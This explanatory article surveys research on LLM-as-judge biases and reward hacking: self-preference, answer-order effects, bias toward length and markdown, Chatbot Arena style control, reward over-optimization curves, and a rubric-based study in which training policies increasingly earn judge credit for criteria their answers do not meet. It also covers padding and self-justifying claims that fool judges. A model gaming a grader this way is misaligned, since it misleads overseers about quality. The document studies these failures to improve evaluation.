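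K2 made these comparisons with three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from any response: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The prescriptive rubrics are prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote a third set for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but K2 weighs the rest against its own learned preferences, so the final ranking is still partly a holistic judgement.

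Moonshot published two of the prohibitions. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!", and it must not explain why it is good or how it has fulfilled the request. The second rule is needed because a judge might treat such a claim as evidence. For example, it might give a note credit for ending with "I have kept this warm and personal", even though that sentence doesn't make the note any warmer.

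A fixed judge can become outdated as the policy starts writing different kinds of answers. Moonshot therefore kept training K2 as a judge (the "critic") during reinforcement learning. K2 was also answering mathematics and programming problems that a program could check, and Moonshot used those answers to update the critic. If the critic had favoured a wrong solution, the program's result could correct it.

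Moonshot says that this also improves the critic's judgement on subjective tasks, but its account of the method includes no experiment that isolates the effect. Some transfer is plausible, since a critic that learns to check calculations might also become better at noticing that a condolence letter gets the dead man's name wrong. But it can't learn from mathematics problems whether a joke in the letter would comfort his widow.

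Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous. The clarity rubric rewards a single definite answer when the user has to choose, and Moonshot says the prescriptive rules penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". Neither published prohibition mentions hedging, so the rules Moonshot used may have been broader than those it published. K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty because of these rubrics. Human graders may not correct this, since the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors when answers were assertive.

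### Favouring familiar work

Self-judging also raises the question of whether models go easy on their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that served as both writers and judges. They counted how often a judge passed a criterion that an answer had actually failed, then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

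A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with itself and other models has a ratio of 1.

Judges showed self-preference even where a program could determine the right verdict. On programming problems, where the judges had to decide whether code would pass each test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. This is less serious than it sounds, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts and a ratio between rare errors can easily become large. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

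For medical conversations from HealthBench, the researchers had no program to determine the right verdict, so they used the majority vote of five large models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it scored itself about 4 points higher than the panel did. Self-preference shifted some models' scores by as much as 10 points. But it wasn't universal, since five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, including both Claude models and both Llama models. Criteria about communication were more susceptible to self-preference than those about accuracy, which makes it a bigger problem for tasks where tone matters most.

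Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in ratings or rubric verdicts, possibly because a judge can recognize its own text more easily beside someone else's. Checking each criterion in a separate call, which costs more, also produced slightly more self-preference than checking them all together. On the instruction-following test, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but didn't remove it.

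These measurements matter most for benchmarks, where a judge compares its own answers with other models'. When K2 ranks its own drafts, a bonus added equally to every draft would cancel out in GRPO. But marking a failed criterion as passed helps only the drafts that failed it. If K2 did this for half the notes that failed to include a memory, many of them would earn the same reward as notes that included one.

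### Which answer comes first

Judges that compare two answers can also be swayed by the order in which the answers appear. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no sign of this in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The judges compared pairs of identical answers and could declare a tie. The shares of verdicts for the first and second answers never differed by more than 0.04.

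Identical answers make this an easy test, though, because the judge only has to recognize that they match. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They put the preferred answer first, then swapped the order and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts lost after the swap |
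|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.8% |

The contrast between GPT-3.5-Turbo and the best 2025 models supports the view that order effects have shrunk. But Qwen3-8B also dates from 2025, and small models like it are attractive as judges because they are cheap to run. Some of the lost verdicts might have changed at random even without a swap. Even so, a 25.4% loss is a concern for K2 because Moonshot used the model to rank its own drafts, especially as Moonshot doesn't say whether K2 compared each pair in both orders. The critic used in training may have been more consistent than the released model.

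A judge can also change its verdicts when the two answers are swapped, yet favour neither position overall, if it favours the first position in some pairs and the second in about as many others. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. When Soumik did this with Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary chatbot answers, 32.8% of the pairs ended as ties. Asking Claude to reason and score several criteria before each verdict reduced ties to 12.5%, and its agreement with human preferences rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

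Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of calls and can make results worse. It lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points on a test where one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing. Whenever a judge picked the better answer in only one order, the procedure replaced a correct verdict with a tie, which counted as wrong. A tie does less harm in training because it gives both drafts the same reward instead of favouring whichever came first.

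### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pick the better answer for a reason that won't hold for the next pair. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. An expert preferred the second response, noting that the first left out the game's name, used unsuitable hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second failed to mention playing in advance.

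OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second response. The o3 model gave three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised the response for its emoji and clear labels, and for stating that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. Moonshot's rule against self-justification is aimed at this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 19 models. GPT-5 broke the experts' written explanations into separate points, and each judge listed its main reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason only once so that a vague remark couldn't count for several points. The best judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Some judges that chose the right response about equally often got very different scores for their reasons. For example, o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower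 than o3's.

The 40% score is better than it looks, because a perfect score was sometimes impossible. The judges gave a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while the experts' lists contained up to seven points. The copy-editors' results in the slop study also suggest that a second expert wouldn't reproduce the first one's list. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the distance from 100%, because both models were scored against the same lists.

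If a judge model gives the same reasons as an expert, that doesn't show those reasons produced its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* by changing information that should have been irrelevant. They had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program. They kept the texts the same but omitted the labels, showed them correctly, reversed them or replaced them with meaningless badges. The judges were five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

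When asked for a verdict followed by an explanation, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the researchers showed them reversed labels and then revealed the true ones. Even when a verdict stayed the same, the wording of its explanation could lean toward the label. This happened with about 43% of Mistral's unchanged verdicts, 25% to 35% of Llama's, and 10% or less for each of the other three judges.

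Other results are harder to interpret. Reversed labels on their own hardly moved verdicts toward the label under the same prompt, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that judges follow labels. The paper also reports that explanations for unchanged verdicts differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, values that high mean the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two defences of the same verdict. The size of the change is therefore doubtful. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

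Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge collect evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the verdict. With this procedure, revealing the true labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. The judges also declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, whereas they almost never did with the direct prompt. A tie is correct when the two summaries are paraphrases of each other, but a judge that declares a tie on most close drafts gives the policy little to learn from.

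Wang and colleagues instead trained a judge on its reasons. A wrong verdict earned nothing. A correct one earned a reward for matching the expert's points, with more credit for putting them near the top of the list:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k \in M} P_k$$

Here *n* is the number of expert points, *M* is the set of positions where the judge's reason matches an expert point, and $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third reasons matched instead, it would be 0.29.

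Training on verdicts alone had made the judge's reasons less like the experts'. With the new reward, the match between their reasons rose from 25% to 37%, and the judge also chose the right answer more often on two benchmarks. When the researchers used this judge to train a policy, the policy scored 7% higher on creative writing in the Arena-Hard benchmark than one trained with a verdict-only judge. But Arena-Hard also uses judge models, so the gain shows that another model preferred the writing, and human readers might not.

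## How length and style earn undeserved reward

Reward models and judge models often reward length, formatting and a confident tone, because these features accompany quality in the training data and are much easier to detect. For example, a judge may give an advertisement credit for its emoji and clear labels, which are present but have little to do with its quality.

Someone who knew the dead man well usually has more to say in a condolence letter, so longer letters will tend to win human comparisons. A reward model could fit those choices by learning what makes a memory moving, or partly fit them by counting words. The longer story won in 65% of Fein and colleagues' Reddit pairs before they balanced the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting bonus for being the longer story would have been log(65/35), or about 0.62.

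Such a bonus does little harm while people write the letters, since they mostly write more when they have more to say, but a policy can add words without adding content. With GRPO, even a small length bonus can determine which drafts training reinforces, because eight drafts may all contain the same memory but will almost never be the same length. Rubrics can also favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion.

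### Nonsense essays and longer answers

Schools and testing companies met this problem before modern chatbots. Software that scores student essays relies on measurable features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial essay-scoring software gave its essays high marks. Rare words and long sentences may well correlate with good writing in students' essays, but BABEL could produce them in meaningless text.

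Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a similar weakness in preference training. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to open questions, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and artificial preferences between chatbot replies. Answers grew longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the extra reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each range, where an improvement can't come from much longer answers.

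| | Open questions | Technical answers | Chatbot replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The last row comes from policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone, with the reward

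$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where *L* is a target length. For open questions the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens earned 1 and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. This formula ignores what an answer contains, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences.

The win rates come from simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation because the longest answers didn't win most often. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons on open questions. The policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. A version trained without the KL penalty averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. They suggest that the penalty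 discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. If so, the length reward worked partly by indirectly encouraging better content.

### The same content with and without markdown

These were small models from 2023, and a reward model fitted to one dataset is a cruder scorer than a recent general-purpose judge. Soumik tested how recent judges respond to formatting. He published the results in April 2026, a year after running the experiments. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two versions of its answers to 50 questions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

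He scored style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose markdown. The last column shows how often each judge chose markdown on 30 pairs that people also compared.

| Judge | All topics | Factual questions | Creative writing | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 | 97% |
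| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | | | | 57% |

The two people were Soumik himself and one volunteer, who gave 60 verdicts between them. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. Soumik left out a third person, who had picked the first response every time.

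He puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points, but that calculation assumes the 60 verdicts were independent, and they came from two people reading the same 30 pairs. Two people, one of whom designed the study, can't show how much readers in general like markdown. The comparison does show that most of the judges had a strong preference where the two readers had almost none.

Ties also make Llama look closer to the two readers than it was. When it didn't choose markdown, it usually declared a tie. It chose prose on only 3% of the pairs, so leaving out ties, it chose markdown 96% of the time. GPT-4o chose prose on 40% of the pairs. Leaving out ties, it chose markdown 57% of the time, the same as the two readers.

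The breakdown by topic matters more than the overall figures for anyone training a model on stories or letters. The five judges' average bias toward markdown was +0.76 for factual questions but only +0.06 for creative writing. The paper claims that every judge except GPT-4o preferred markdown on every topic, but Claude's score for creative writing is zero. Each judge's score for a topic rests on 20 comparisons, so the individual figures are rough. Still, markdown bias looks like a much bigger problem for medical advice than for condolence letters.

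Soumik also tested length by having Gemini expand short answers, without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. He scored each judge's preference for the longer version in the same way, and got +0.44 for Llama, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude. In 16 of the 50 pairs, though, Gemini's version was shorter than the original, so the longer text wasn't always the padded one.

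In another test, he cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore recognize a more complete answer without generally favouring longer ones, while the other three tended to reward padding as well as substance.

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced Claude's bias toward markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also moved GPT-4o's score for length from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, a change that a developer who tested only for formatting would have missed.

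### Twelve biases

Many other features can mislead a judge. Zhou and colleagues sort twelve biases into four groups. Seven concern the surface of an answer: its length, citations, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two come from the surrounding context, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. The rest come from the order of the answers and from cues to the writer's gender or race.

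To test each surface feature, the researchers took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the preferred answer and added it to the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the preferred answer was still better. The table shows the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two rows are for scalar reward models.

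| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 6.3% |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the unaltered pairs, at 83.0% and 83.1%. But across all the biases that applied to them, the Skywork model lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%. A developer who compared only their ordinary accuracy would therefore have no reason to choose the more robust one.

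These percentages count only the verdicts that got worse. Across all twelve biases, Claude went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 pairs but from wrong to right on 291 others, so its overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Some of the 384 were probably close calls that any rewrite could have changed. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

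The researchers filtered out pairs where the rewrite had changed which answer was better, but they also discarded pairs where the new style had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark may therefore lack the rewrites most likely to mislead a strong judge.

### Restyling 600 scientific ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) applied a similar test to scientific ideas, which judge models increasingly screen before anyone spends money on an experiment. The researchers took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each in 15 ways. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims or emphasizing novelty. Others removed the supporting substance or introduced a logical flaw, and a few combined weak content with persuasive language. Judges rated each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and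 clarity.

Their style bias index simplifies to the average size of the difference between two scores:

$$\text{SBI} = \text{mean}\,\big|J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrased})\big|$$

The paraphrase controls for the effect of rewording alone. The index averaged 0.566 across four general-purpose judges, but random variation in a judge's scores also raises the index because it ignores the direction of each difference. The effect on rankings is easier to interpret. When the researchers ranked all 600 ideas in one style and then in another, an average of about five of the top 30 ideas (15.9%) changed.

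They also compared sound ideas in plain language with weak ideas in persuasive language. On average, the four judges scored the sound idea higher only 55% of the time, but they varied widely. When given no background literature, the small model Qwen3.5-4B favoured the sound idea 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 1%. Llama may have given many pairs equal scores, since ties count as failures. Leaving Llama out raises the average to 70%.

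Some of the measured bias may be justified. Style affected the clarity ratings most, and a verbose or grandiose rewrite can be less clear. Human checkers also judged that only about nine in ten of the style-only rewrites kept the same quality. For the version that combined vision, novelty and practical promise, the figure was 82.5%.

### Style in people's votes

Style also affects which answers people prefer. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking started by the research group LMSYS, users compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In 2024 OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top, well above where most observers expected it. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared some of its answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and line breaks. But Claude also refused slightly too many requests, so style wasn't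 the only reason for the result.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the group controlled for length and markdown. The method, called style control, adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. In general form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(q_A - q_B + \sum_k \beta_k\,(x_{A,k} - x_{B,k})\Big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality scores of the two models, $x_{A,k}$ measures style feature *k* of model A's answer, such as its length or number of headings, and $\beta_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. A regression estimates every $q$ and $\beta$ together from all the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the $q$ values, which predict the winner when both answers have the same style.

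Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times. A's answer is longer in 900 of these comparisons and wins 60% of them. It is shorter in the other 100 and wins 30%. A therefore wins 570 votes overall and ranks above B. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the style term be +β when A's answer is longer and −β when it is shorter. With *q* as A's quality minus B's, the votes give two equations:

$$q + \beta = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41 \qquad q - \beta = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85$$

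Adding them gives *q* = −0.22, and subtracting them gives β = 0.63. At equal length, A would win σ(−0.22), or about 45%, of the votes, so B moves ahead.

This reversal depends heavily on the 100 comparisons in which A's answer was shorter. If A had won 40 of them instead of 30, *q* would be zero and the models would tie. When a model's answers are nearly always longer than its rivals', the adjustment has few such comparisons to use, and the regression's estimate of the effect of length depends more on data from other models.

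Adding more features doesn't remove this difficulty. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to the number of emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), who worked on the extension, caution that the method is still observational and that positive sentiment may be correlated with better answers.

### When the longer answer deserves to win

That caution applies to length as well. Suppose A's medical answers are longer because they explain when to call an ambulance, and users vote for them because of that warning. If the regression includes length but has no separate measure of completeness, it attributes part of the warning's value to length and lowers A's score. Votes alone can't distinguish users who want the warning from users who are impressed by length.

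Separating style from substance requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. Soumik's markdown pairs do this for formatting. His expanded answers were meant to do it for length, and his truncated answers test whether a judge still values completeness. Without the truncated answers, a judge that always chose the shorter answer might seem to resist padding. Ji and colleagues go further by varying style and substance separately and also setting them against each other.

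Even a perfect experiment of this kind shows only that style influenced the verdict, not whether it should have. A numbered list can make a medication schedule easier to follow, so a reader can reasonably prefer it. Soumik therefore needed people to compare the same pairs, and the small number of readers is a serious limitation. With several hundred, he could have measured how much formatting people want for each kind of question and counted only the excess as bias.

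Preferences alone still wouldn't show whether the formatting helped. For medical advice, a developer could give each reader one of the two versions at random and ask what dose to take and when to see a doctor. If readers of the list answered more accurately, the list would deserve a higher score, even from a judge that usually gives lists lower scores. There is no such test for a condolence letter, so the developer would have to ask bereaved readers which version they would rather receive.

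### What the remedies remove

The most direct remedy is to make length cost something. Singhal and colleagues tried changing the reward to

$$r' = r + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)s$$

where *N* is the maximum length they wanted and *s* is a running estimate of the standard deviation of rewards. If *N* is 200 tokens, adding 50 tokens to a letter lowers its reward by a quarter of a standard deviation. A padded sentence will rarely earn that back. A second memory may not earn it back either, if the reward model is poor at recognizing a good memory, and the policy would then learn to leave it out.

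The penalty worked only on the chatbot replies, where it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter answers won 44% of comparisons with ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training. Scaling the rewards by their recent mean and standard deviation did better on open questions, where answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary training. If the simulated annotators favoured length, both methods may have been better than these figures suggest.

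Developers can also balance the reward model's training pairs so that longer answers don't win more often than shorter ones. For open questions, this changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently the model had learned little apart from length, or balancing had left too few pairs to learn from. Adding artificial pairs instead of balancing lowered the correlation only to 0.35, but accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

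Balancing worked much better for Fein and colleagues' Reddit stories, where tens of thousands of pairs remained. But it still discards useful data when length reflects something useful. If a fuller medical answer usually wins because it includes a necessary warning, balancing removes some of the pairs that show why the warning matters.

Formatting is easier to handle because a program can strip it out before the judge reads the answer. Soumik recommends either stripping it or telling the judge to ignore it. Stripping loses almost nothing in letters and stories, but with a medication schedule, the reward would no longer favour a clear list over a dense paragraph. The judge also couldn't tell whether the policy had followed a request for a table.

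Developers can also train the judge to resist these features. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional rejected answers that contained mistakes but had a feature such as confidence or attractive formatting. Adding these examples to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reduced the share of correct verdicts it lost to such features from 20.7% to 10.8%. But its agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, fell from 53.4% to 49.7%.

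The trained judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but on 77.4% of the pairs designed to mislead it. A judge that ignored style should have done about equally well on both, unless the filtering had made the altered pairs easier. The trained judge may instead have learned to treat the stylistic features as signs of a bad answer, because the answer with the feature was always the worse one in its extra training examples. The same was true in the test, so this habit would have raised its score there. Elsewhere, a judge with this habit could mark down a good answer for being confident or well organized.

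Warning a judge about style can also distort its scores. When Ji and colleagues asked judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the results barely changed. When a strong language model wrote a specific warning for each idea, the four general-purpose judges favoured sound ideas over weak but polished ones 85% of the time, up from 55%. But their style bias index rose from 0.566 to 0.999, because the warnings changed the scores of ideas whose substance was the same. With warnings from a small model trained to write them, the judges favoured the sound ideas 90% of the time and the index was 0.501. Nearly all of the benefit of these warnings came from helping judges recognize substance, and style still affected scores almost as much as it did without them.

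A judge can even get a low bias score by giving everything nearly the same score. This apparently happened with OpenReviewer, a model specialized in reviewing papers, when Ji and colleagues gave it background literature from the idea's field. Its index was just 0.078, but it never scored a sound idea above a weak one, whichever was better written.

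## What happens when a model is trained against the score

Training can turn a judge's small biases into large faults in the model, because the model becomes more likely to give every kind of answer that the judge overrates. A habit that appears in one answer in fifty at the start of training can appear in nearly all of them by the end.

### The over-optimization curve

This damage is hard to measure, because a developer who could measure true quality would train on it directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using one reward model in place of the human graders and treating its scores, which they called the gold reward, as true quality. They then trained other reward models as proxies for it, optimized against the proxies, and found that the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

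They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no change to the policy's weights. The alternative was reinforcement learning. Formulas with two fitted constants described the gold reward in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers, so each distance corresponds to a sample size.

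| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these invented constants, picking the letter with the highest proxy score from a million is hardly better than picking it from 16. Doubling β to 0.4 would halve both the peak's height and the distance at which it occurs.

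The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more gently because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks when *d* is about 2.7 and reaches zero when *d* is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so the two distances aren't comparable.

They also found that a KL penalty didn't change how much gold reward the policy had at a given distance from its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, by limiting how far the policy moved.

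Training without a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

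These experiments are now old, and the policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment had only 1.2 billion parameters. The curve is also less useful for planning than it seems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit rule for how the curve changes with the number of human comparisons, so a developer can't use it to work out how many more to buy.

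### Credit for things that aren't there

Training against a judge model with a rubric produces a similar pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes. The judge can credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, and the rubric can leave out something that matters.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but they did not use its grades in training. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B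 agreed on 92% of both.

To track errors during training, they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the training judge starts giving a condolence note credit for including a memory (5 points) and offering specific help (2 points). If all three reference judges find no specific help in the note, the rate is 2/7, or 29%. If even one of them accepts a vague offer as specific help, the rate is zero.

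| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no reference judge could find. With two larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a more capable policy didn't help.

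The rate is a share, so it can also rise because genuine improvements run out, which seems to be part of what happened. The medical policy's reward, as judged by the panel, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores rose throughout. Random changes in the judge's verdicts also count as new credit, which may help explain why the rate was already 39% at the first check.

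Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The original model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the policy reached 29.3% at step 200 but fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. The paper reports that the policy trained with the weak judge lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the loss is 19% by the paper's own figures. Either way, the model still had a better rubric score after training with the weak judge than before.

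Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the training judges were wrong. They had GPT-5.4 describe each of 53,447 wrongly credited cases in one sentence, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error.

| Error | Share of cases | Invented example |
|---|---:|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names the dead man and recalls a particular occasion" passes on the name alone |
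| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Offers specific help" passes because the writer sounds willing |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Describes how they met" passes on a general remark about their friendship |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type barely differed between judges or subjects, or over the course of training. The policy apparently produced more and more answers that triggered the judge's existing errors, rather than new kinds of error. The researchers suggest that these errors reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics, but they tested only two training judges, both made by OpenAI, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

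The panel makes mistakes too. To check it, the researchers used about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts by experts in each subject, on answers from older GPT-4 models. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which gives equal importance to recognizing passes and failures. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so on this test the strong training judge was about as good as the judges checking it. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's errors, or reasonable differences over how strictly to read a criterion. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so it was the weaker judge on this test too, but by a smaller margin than the panel's verdicts suggest.

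### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier judges are too expensive for many developers to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view:

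$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

Here ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being given the rubric, the gap shrinks toward zero.

The method works because the original model could already satisfy most of the rubric when shown it. The panel gave the model's answers to the medical prompts 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of what the policy learns in this kind of training is therefore how to guess which criteria a rubric will contain.

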